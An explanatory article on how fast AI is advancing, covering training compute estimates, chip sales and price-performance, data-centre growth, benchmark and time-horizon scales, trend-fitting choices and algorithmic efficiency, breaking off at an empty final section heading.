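# How Fast Artificial Intelligence Is Advancing

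## How rates of progress are expressed and compared

The pace of AI progress is how quickly artificial intelligence systems, and the resources used to build them, improve. Researchers track it with many measures, including the amount of computation used to train a model, the price of the chips that perform it, test scores, the length of the jobs a system can finish without help, and how much customers spend. Companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars based on where they expect these numbers to go, and policymakers use them to decide how early to act. People who accept the same numbers still draw opposite conclusions from them, sometimes because they disagree about the world, but quite often because one is talking about an input and the other about its effects, or because they have plotted the same data on different scales.

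### Training and running a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers set the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through up to trillions of examples, mostly text, predicting what comes next. After an error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

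Further training, most importantly here reinforcement learning (RL), then makes this broad base more useful. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the better ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check answers automatically, so developers can run RL on a very large scale in those fields. Since OpenAI released its first o1 models in September 2024, developers have used RL to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps require computation each time someone uses the model (the stage known as inference), so developers can now improve answers by using more computation during either training or inference.

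Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Outside estimates put the largest training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2025. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, but analysts use different cutoffs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, uses the top five models for its trend in training compute, but only models that set a new record for its trend in capability.

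### From inputs to use

Money buys chips and pays researchers. Chips supply compute, and compute, methods and data together produce a model with certain abilities, which people then put to use or leave alone. Every link in this chain has its own rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of figures updated in November 2026, has the training compute of frontier language models growing 5× a year since 2020 and the cost of training growing 3.5× a year. Spending can grow more slowly than compute because a dollar buys more computing each year, about 1.49× more since 2023. (3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, though the figures cover different years and the close match is partly luck.)

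Researchers have found that each tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve a model's performance by a predictable amount. These regularities are known as scaling laws. Performance does not rise in proportion to compute, so five times the compute does not make a model five times better at a task. Scaling laws also do not predict how valuable an improvement will be. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

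The use of AI is tied even more loosely to its capability. Coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that matched doctors' diagnoses in research settings often needed another three to five years for approval, integration and staff training. Even within programming, a large rise in measured capability has accompanied a small and uncertain change in working speed. The research organisation METR expresses capability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a statistical fit predicts that a system succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the rise of this horizon from about one hour to about five over 2025 and 2026 with METR's own studies of programmers,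 in which the effect of AI help ranged from roughly 20% slower work to roughly 20% faster.

### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at Q and grows by a factor g each year, it stands at Q × gᵗ after t years. Analysts state such a rate in three ways: as the yearly factor g, as a doubling time, or in orders of magnitude (factors of ten, often shortened to OOMs) per year. The doubling time is the t that makes gᵗ equal to 2. Taking logarithms gives t = ln 2 / ln g in years, or

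doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by log₁₀ g orders of magnitude a year, and its doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. Growth of 5× a year is therefore 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, with a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | OOMs per year | Growth over five years |
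|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | 20.9 months | 0.17 | 7× |
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 | 32× |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 | 98× |
| 3.3× | 7.0 months | 0.52 | 390× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 100,000× |

The last column shows why modest disagreements about a rate matter so much. Growth rates of 5× and 2.5× per year produce results that differ by a factor of two after one year and 32 after five.

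When two rates act together, their yearly factors multiply and their orders of magnitude add, but doubling times can't be combined in either way. For instance, effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (how much less compute a given level of performance needs as methods improve). If compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, and doubles every 3.1 months. The efficiency figure is much less certain than the compute figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 3×, with a possible range of 2× to 6×, so effective compute could be growing anywhere from 10× to 30× a year.

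### One record on three scales

Test scores run from 0 to 100%, so they cannot grow exponentially for long. To compare models over longer periods, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests (benchmarks, in the field's word) into a single scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a number for how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Having fitted this to 179 models, they found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year in a roughly straight line. They also found that capability predicts METR's time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a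 perfect fit) by the formula: horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

Together, the two equations express the same steady rise in three different ways. The table below starts at 1.60, the paper's estimate for GPT-4 in March 2023, and adds 0.55 a year. The last column is for an invented benchmark with difficulty 2.70 and α = 4.

| Year | Capability | Time horizon | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
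| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 1% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 10% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 90% |
| 4 | 3.80 | 210 hours | 99% |

Whether progress in this table is accelerating depends on the measure. Capability rises by the same amount every year. The horizon grows by more hours of work each year, but its doubling time stays at about four months. The benchmark score rises faster until year two and then slows almost to a halt, so someone who saw only that column might report that AI progress had stalled. For a quantity that grows exponentially, "accelerating" usually means that the doubling time is getting shorter, and for an index such as the ECI, that the yearly gain in points is getting larger.

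None of these scales can be assumed to be the true one. Vaintrob, in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that most benchmark scores have no natural unit because designers choose which tasks to include, so ten points near the bottom can represent much more or much less progress than ten points near the top. Vaintrob is less concerned about time horizons, since hours of human work are a real quantity, but Lewis has more doubts about them. METR's horizon was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single version change would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Lewis suspects that the exponential trend arises because people need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them. The index is no more reliable, because its even spacing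 comes from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve. Despite these problems, one can usually say which of two models is better, but much less often by how much.

Some writers measure progress in time. *Over eight months of progress in two* does this for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, by estimating how long the model's gain would have taken at the earlier pace. One advantage is that the date at which an older trend passed a given level stays the same when the vertical axis is rescaled. But a record-setting model lies above all the older data, so the old trend has to be extended. A straight line on one scale can be a curve on another, so the estimate then depends on which scale is used.

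### Fitting a trend

To calculate a rate of progress, an analyst first decides which models to include. Epoch AI and METR normally include a model only if it outperformed every earlier model when it was released. They then plot the models' scores against their release dates, using the logarithm of the score for quantities that grow exponentially, and fit a straight line by least squares. The slope of that line is the rate of progress.

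The start date of a trend line can greatly change its slope. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is 196 days for a line that begins in 2019, 131 days for 2023 and 89 days for 2024. These equal growth of about 3.6×, 6.9× and 17× per year. A later start may describe the present better, but it rests on fewer models, and an unusually good or bad model at either end can change the slope.

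The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate. On METR's previous task set, the trend line from 2023 had a doubling time of 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR described this as 20% more rapid progress, based on the drop in doubling time. The same change is a 26% increase in doublings per year and a 50% increase in the yearly growth factor, from 4.6× to 6.9×.

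A trend can be fitted with one line or two, and with two, the estimated speed-up depends on how the data are split. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts a single break in the ECI at April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after, a speed-up of a little under twofold. Epoch AI has also divided the index by type of model, which gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, a speed-up of well over twofold.

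Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, so the better test is how well they predict later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked them against the models that came later. On three of four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted the later models best. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

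Epoch AI points out that the three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where RL works best, and that other skills may not have sped up as much. Lewis suggests that part of the acceleration could come from how progress is measured, because benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and METR's task set joins short tasks to long ones close to where its trend bends. Lewis calls this far from conclusive. WeirdML's steady line is consistent with both explanations.

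The type of curve fitted to the data can reverse the conclusion about whether progress is slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models. In their fit, growth began to slow on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured error in raw minutes, so a half-hour error on a recent model counts for more than a hundredfold error on GPT-2. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to errors of the same ratio.

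Later models did not fit the S-curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. METR's best estimates for models available in June 2025, when the curve turned, were between one and a half and two hours, which implies a ceiling of perhaps four hours. METR measured Opus 4.6, which it added later in the month the paper appeared, at about twelve hours. Ge and colleagues had offered their curve mainly to warn that such forecasts are fragile, and METR largely agrees. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and METR declines to fit an S-curve because tiny differences in the data would move the ceiling enormously.

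### Fast and gradual transformation

Writers use these rates to support two broad kinds of conclusion, fast transformation and gradual transformation. In a fast transformation, AI comes to do most intellectual work within years, and the economy and society change on a similar timescale. Many versions include a feedback loop in which AI takes over AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate take place within months. In a gradual transformation, the changes may eventually be large, but they spread over decades. Progress in capabilities could slow, or organisations, regulators and infrastructure could take years to adapt, however capable the technology is.

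The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, has drawn up four scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030 in collaboration with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In these scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. The report treats all four as plausible and finds little agreement among experts about which is most likely. The scenarios do not match the two families neatly, because they describe what AI systems will be able to do, not how quickly people will use them. A stall would point towards gradual transformation, and an acceleration would make fast transformation more likely. If progress continues at its recent pace, either could follow. Even if time horizons keep doubling every few months, transformation could still be gradual if hospitals and small firms adopt AI as slowly as they have so far.

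## Chips, data centres and training runs

Whether AI keeps its recent pace depends partly on chips, buildings, electricity and the money to pay for them. Some of these are easy to observe. Large data centres show up in satellite images, and listed chipmakers must report their revenue. The compute used to train a single model is much harder to establish, because the leading developers mostly keep it secret. The table lists the rates that Epoch AI published in 2026 and the kind of record each is based on.

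| Quantity | Growth per year | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5× | Developers' figures where they exist, otherwise inference |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | Chip prices and estimated chip use |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× (about 6× in 2023) | Company accounts, analysts, press reports |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | Sales, specifications and prices of 24 chips |
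| Computing power of the largest site, since August 2024 | 3.3× | Satellite images, permits, company disclosures |
| Electrical power of the largest site, since mid-2024 | 2.3× | The same |

### Working out the compute of a training run

Where a developer publishes no figure, analysts work from the hardware or from the model, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, explains. From the hardware,

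training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time,

where utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If 29,000 H100s run for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 10²⁶ operations.

From the model, the usual approximation is

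training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses on each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it.

If neither method is possible, analysts can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know. This is the weakest method, because a developer with better algorithms gets higher scores from the same compute and so appears to have used more. The method matters more now because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. As a result, the figures for recent models are much less certain than those for earlier ones.

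Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found in *AI and Compute* (2018) that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× a year. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues used a larger set of models in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) and found a doubling time of about six months, or 4× a year. The 2018 estimate covered the years when researchers first moved from a few graphics cards to large clusters, which was a one-time jump. Growth has since slowed considerably but continued. Over eight years, compute would grow by a factor of 300 million at 11.5× a year and 390,000 at 5× a year.

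### Anthropic's disclosure

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, and that public estimates of the company's training runs are typically too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had put the largest runs above 10²⁶ by the end of 2025, and fivefold growth over the next year would take them above 5 × 10²⁶. So some frontier models used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implies for the largest run.

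The same discussion contains a good example of how such an error arises. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, had put the 4.x versions of Claude Opus at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, reasoning partly from what Anthropic charges for them. A price and an assumed profit margin suggest how big a model is, and its size suggests how much text it needed. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active weights and 120 tokens per weight. After the disclosure, Nesov's guess was 450 billion and 60. Put into the formula above, these give:

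- before: 6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶
- after: 6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 0.7 × 10²⁶

Two fairly modest changes cut the estimate by a factor of four, and both sets of assumptions looked reasonable from outside.

Errors in these estimates affect the long-run growth rate less than the recent one. If the estimates for 2020 are right but those for 2026 are three times too high, training compute grew 4.2× a year over the six years (5 / 3^(1/6)), rather than 5×. If they are ten times too high, it grew 3.4× a year. But if the whole error arose in the last two years, growth in those years was 2.9× a year (5 / √3) with a threefold error and only 1.6× with a tenfold error. It seems safe to say that training compute has grown several-fold a year since 2020, but much less safe to say that it is still growing 5× a year.

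The error may be smaller for the trend as a whole. Kaplan's statement covers one developer and only "most" of its models, and Nesov considers it consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Epoch AI fits its trend to the top five models, some of which may come from companies that use compute less sparingly. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. He also attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and argued that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders expect.

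A company's total spending is no substitute for the missing figures. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, growing about 4× a year, compared with 3× for OpenAI. The run of 10²⁶ operations in the example above takes 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $175 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent in the quarter. Most of the money must go elsewhere, mainly to serving customers and running research experiments, so either total spending or the size of the largest training run can grow much faster than the other.

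### Chip sales

Chip sales can be estimated despite the secrecy around individual models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines revenue figures, company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many chips of each type the main designers have delivered. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit performance by the H100's. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s. For most estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The estimates are best for Nvidia, which has disclosed the most, and worst for Amazon's Trainium chips. This uncertainty is large for the number of chips delivered but matters less for the growth rate, provided that the error stays about the same from year to year.

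The computing power of new chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023, in the rush after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5× a year since. The total computing power in existence grew about 3.3× a year from 2022, according to Epoch AI. That average is higher than the recent growth in sales because it includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate.

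Sales growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI finds the slowdown statistically insignificant and notes that it may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Sales can also change sharply from one quarter to the next. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

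### What a dollar buys

To measure price-performance, Epoch AI divides the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ(performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ(priceᵢ × unitsᵢ),

where i runs over 24 types of chip, performance is the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the numbers, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. A line through the logarithms of twelve quarterly values, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, rises 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, a little faster than the two years usually given for Moore's law, the historical growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

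Growth was uneven around this average. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while buyers were still mostly purchasing H100s, then roughly doubled in a year as they switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A trend fitted to one slow period and one fast one could easily mislead, but a longer comparison gives this one some support. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so its performance per dollar is 37 times as high. Over nine years, that is also growth of 49% a year.

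Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin, while Google and Amazon get the chips they design at closer to manufacturing cost. Google's TPU v6e therefore delivers about 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, while Nvidia's GB300 delivers only 2.3 times. If companies get more of their computing from such in-house chips, the measured average performance per dollar will rise even if no chip improves.

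Training compute has grown mostly because budgets have grown. Its growth is roughly the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in the computing a dollar buys (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2). On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 76% of the growth (ln 3.5 / ln 5.2) and cheaper computing for the other 24%. The three rates are not fully independent, because analysts estimate the cost of a run largely from the same figures for chips and hours that give its compute. If budgets stopped growing, better chips alone would raise training compute by about half each year.

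### Energy and memory

Electricity use depends on how much computing a chip performs per watt. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the best chips had historically doubled their efficiency about every two years, but that analysis predates Blackwell. The data-centre records in the table give a rough update. The largest site's computing power grows 3.3× a year and its electrical power 2.3×, so computing per watt grows 3.3 / 2.3, or about 1.4× a year. This matches Rahman's rate but gives it only weak support, because the computing figure for most sites is itself estimated from electrical power and chip efficiency.

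Peak arithmetic speed also leaves out memory. A chip running a large model spends much of its time fetching weights and earlier text, and exchanging results with other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an index, introduced in November 2026, that accounts for memory and communication. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6× in a year, against 2.6× for 8-bit computing power. The usual hardware figures may well understate how fast the supply of computing for using AI, as opposed to training it, has grown.

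### Data centres from above

Epoch AI tracks individual sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements. These sources mostly show a site's electrical capacity, which analysts convert into computing power using the efficiency of its operator's main chips. A few operators disclose which chips they use. For the record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects its estimate of computing power to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth four times out of five, and the opening date to be within three months.

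The largest known AI data centre had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s in August 2024. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The growth rate of 3.3× a year comes from only ten observations, all from before Colossus 2 took the lead. When the analysts varied the data at random within the likely errors, 90% of the fitted rates fell between 2.3× and 5.1×. The database also covered only 26% of the world's AI computing power in March 2026 and 44% by September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The researchers looked for the biggest sites first, so their record of the largest is probably more complete than these percentages suggest, though they may have missed one outside the United States.

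The largest site may not host the largest training run, because its owner may divide the chips among many jobs and a developer can link several sites for one run. At 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days. Data centre size was evidently not the reason most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that level.

### How long the growth can last

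If the largest training runs grow 5× a year and the supply of new computing power grows 2.5×, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year. That can't continue indefinitely, but the share starts out tiny. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier example are about 0.14% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold by the end of 2025. (The *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million, which changes little here.) Doubling every year, the share would pass 10% only around 2032. If the largest runs are smaller than the public estimates, their share is smaller too, and the trend could continue for longer.

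The leading companies will run into this limit much earlier than any single run does. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic's spending grows 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, while world spending on AI chips rose only about 1.6×, from $38.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $60.1 billion a year later. Those rates imply that the three companies' share roughly doubles each year. At that pace it would reach about half in 2026 and all of the world's AI compute in 2027, which won't happen. Some of the extra spending may reflect higher rental prices, since demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But Epoch AI expects that within a few years the top companies' growth could depend much more directly on total chip production. They could then keep enlarging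 their training runs only by taking chips from customers and experiments, or by getting the industry to build faster.

A gigawatt site, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes around 2.1 years to build, and construction is hard to speed up at short notice. Most of the large sites that will open before 2029 must therefore already be in preparation, so projections based on known plans are more informative than a trend line alone up to about 2028. Epoch AI expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. This is somewhat below the fitted trend, which gives about 5 million for that date, but within its range of error. Delays are more likely than early openings.

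An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers join them in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, rather than the supply of logic dies, limited production in 2025. Dies could still become a bottleneck because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all the leading AI chips. An interruption there would affect nearly every developer at once, and growth trends do not account for that possibility.

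Financing looks like less of a constraint in the short run than the scale of spending suggests. Investment in data centres, their hardware and networks was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. In June, Epoch AI projected that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies would then have to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors. But a case study of Anthropic concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

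Raising the supply of new computing power 2.5× a year looks harder to sustain over a longer period. With chips improving 49% a year, it requires spending to grow about 1.7× a year (2.5 / 1.49). Worldwide AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Four more years of that growth would bring it to about $8 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of the current annual output of the United States. Investors might spend that much if AI were by then doing a large part of the economy's work, but otherwise it seems unlikely.

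The *AI Index Report 2026* puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. If computing power grows 2.5× a year and computing power per watt grows 1.4×, demand for electricity will grow about 1.8× a year. At that rate, it would exceed 500 gigawatts by the end of 2030, slightly more than the average consumption of the United States.

Epoch AI reached a more optimistic conclusion in a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It extrapolated the compute, power and data needed for training to 2030 and judged that each potential bottleneck could probably be overcome. On its dashboard, Epoch still describes the trends as set to continue through 2030. The two results are compatible, because the largest training runs need far less than the whole industry does. Even so, if the compute used in the largest runs grows 5× a year from 10²⁶ operations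 at the end of 2025, it will reach about 3 × 10²⁹ at the end of 2030. On the earlier assumptions, a 100-day run of that size would occupy some 90 million H100-equivalents, or half as many with 8-bit numbers. That is sixty times the capacity of Colossus 2. To provide it at a single site, builders would have to almost triple the record capacity every year for three years after Hyperion opens.

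## How fast AI software becomes more efficient

Money and chips determine how much compute goes into a model. How capable a model comes out also depends on its design, the training method and the data, all of which developers keep improving. Algorithmic efficiency measures these improvements by the compute they save at a given level of performance. (The word "algorithmic" is customary but a little misleading, since most estimates also count better data.)

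Effective compute is compute multiplied by software efficiency. If compute grows 5× a year, effective compute grows 15× when efficiency grows 3×, and 30× when efficiency grows 6×. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 41% of the growth in the first case and 53% in the second. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a lower estimate for compute growth, 3.75× a year, based on chips improving 1.5× and investment growing 2.5×. Multiplying this by 3× for algorithms gives 11.25×, which the paper rounds down to 10× a year.

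All of these sums depend on the efficiency figure, and published estimates of it run from under 2× to about 60× a year.

### Inferring the rate

Nobody measures algorithmic efficiency at the frontier, because a developer would have to train a model of today's size with the methods of several years ago, at great cost and for no commercial benefit. It is easier to measure how much compute newer methods need to match an old result. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented published image classifiers and found that researchers could by then match AlexNet, the record-setting model of 2012, with 44 times less compute. But the compute saved in matching an old model doesn't show how much the newer methods add to a very large one.

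At the frontier, analysts therefore estimate how much improvement the growth in compute should have produced and attribute the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder with the Solow residual, the economic growth left after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital. Economists usually attribute that residual to technology.

When efficiency growth is calculated by dividing growth in effective compute by growth in training compute, an error in either figure changes the result. If capabilities rose as if effective compute had grown 15× a year, and training compute grew 5×, then efficiency grew 3×. But if training compute was overestimated threefold over two years, it grew only 2.9× a year, and efficiency must have grown 5.2×. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that training compute was overestimated, and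 Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capability.

The answer also depends on what counts as the same performance, a problem that Anson Ho discusses in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, for instance, can greatly raise a model's mathematics scores without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Whether this counts as a large gain in efficiency or none depends on which of the two abilities is measured.

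### Text prediction

The "3× a year" in many forecasts comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law for the loss L, a model's average error in predicting the next token:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and dataset, because text is not fully predictable, and A, B, α and β are constants. To bring in progress, the researchers assumed that a model from year Y performs as if its weights and data had grown since a reference year Y₀:

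effective N = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)), effective D = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀)).

Fitting the loss equation with effective parameters and effective data in place of N and D gives the rates a and b. Training compute is about 6ND, so better software alone multiplies effective compute by exp(a + b) each year and doubles it every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

The researchers used data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their losses on standard collections of text. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. In the version they preferred, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

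Extending the trend across 2014 to 2023 implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000×, but Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000× in their data. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, and they attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to that growth.

Compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate with any regression. This regression also treats all developers at a given date as equally good. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction by up to about an order of magnitude. Ho calls this potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The essay also widens the paper's interval to 1.5×–64× after a data update. However, a 2025 estimate by Whitfill and two colleagues was also 3× a year.

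### Benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to programming or reasoning. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues therefore used their combined capability scale, and related a model's capability C to its training compute F by

C = k log F + b.

Here k measures how much capability a proportional increase in compute adds, and b measures the quality of the software. Estimating k required models that differed in compute but not in method. Three of Meta's LLaMA families, each with four models, met this condition and had enough test results. Their average k was 0.168. With k fixed, b could be calculated for every model, and among frontier models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. If compute had stayed constant, the best models would still have gained about 0.3 units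 of capability a year, a little over half of their actual 0.55.

This estimate is based on only twelve models from one company. LLaMA 2 alone gives k = 0.20 and a gain of 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and 20×. A smaller k means that extra compute helps less, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to software. With the statistical uncertainty for each family included, the estimates range from 1× a year, which would mean no progress, to 50×.

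Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dealt with the differences between developers directly. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores y on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

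The period effect measures improvements that spread through the whole field. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, these improvements cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5× a year. On a set of hard mathematics problems the factor was 11, or 4.4× a year. Individual models differed much more. Even after allowing for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th to reach the same score.

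At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's view. Timing may explain part of the difference, since their data end in March 2025. Their compute figures also look doubtful. They compare GPT-4.5 with Llama 2 70B and put the growth in compute between the best models at nearly 5,000×. Meta trained the 70 billion weights of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ operations, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷. That is about forty times the level that, by outside estimates, the largest training runs passed by the end of 2025. In the regression, GPT-4.5 also ranks lower in efficiency among OpenAI's models than Llama 2 70B does among Meta's, which is what an overestimate of its compute would produce. A lower estimate would attribute less of the performance to compute and more to software.

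### Taking the gains apart

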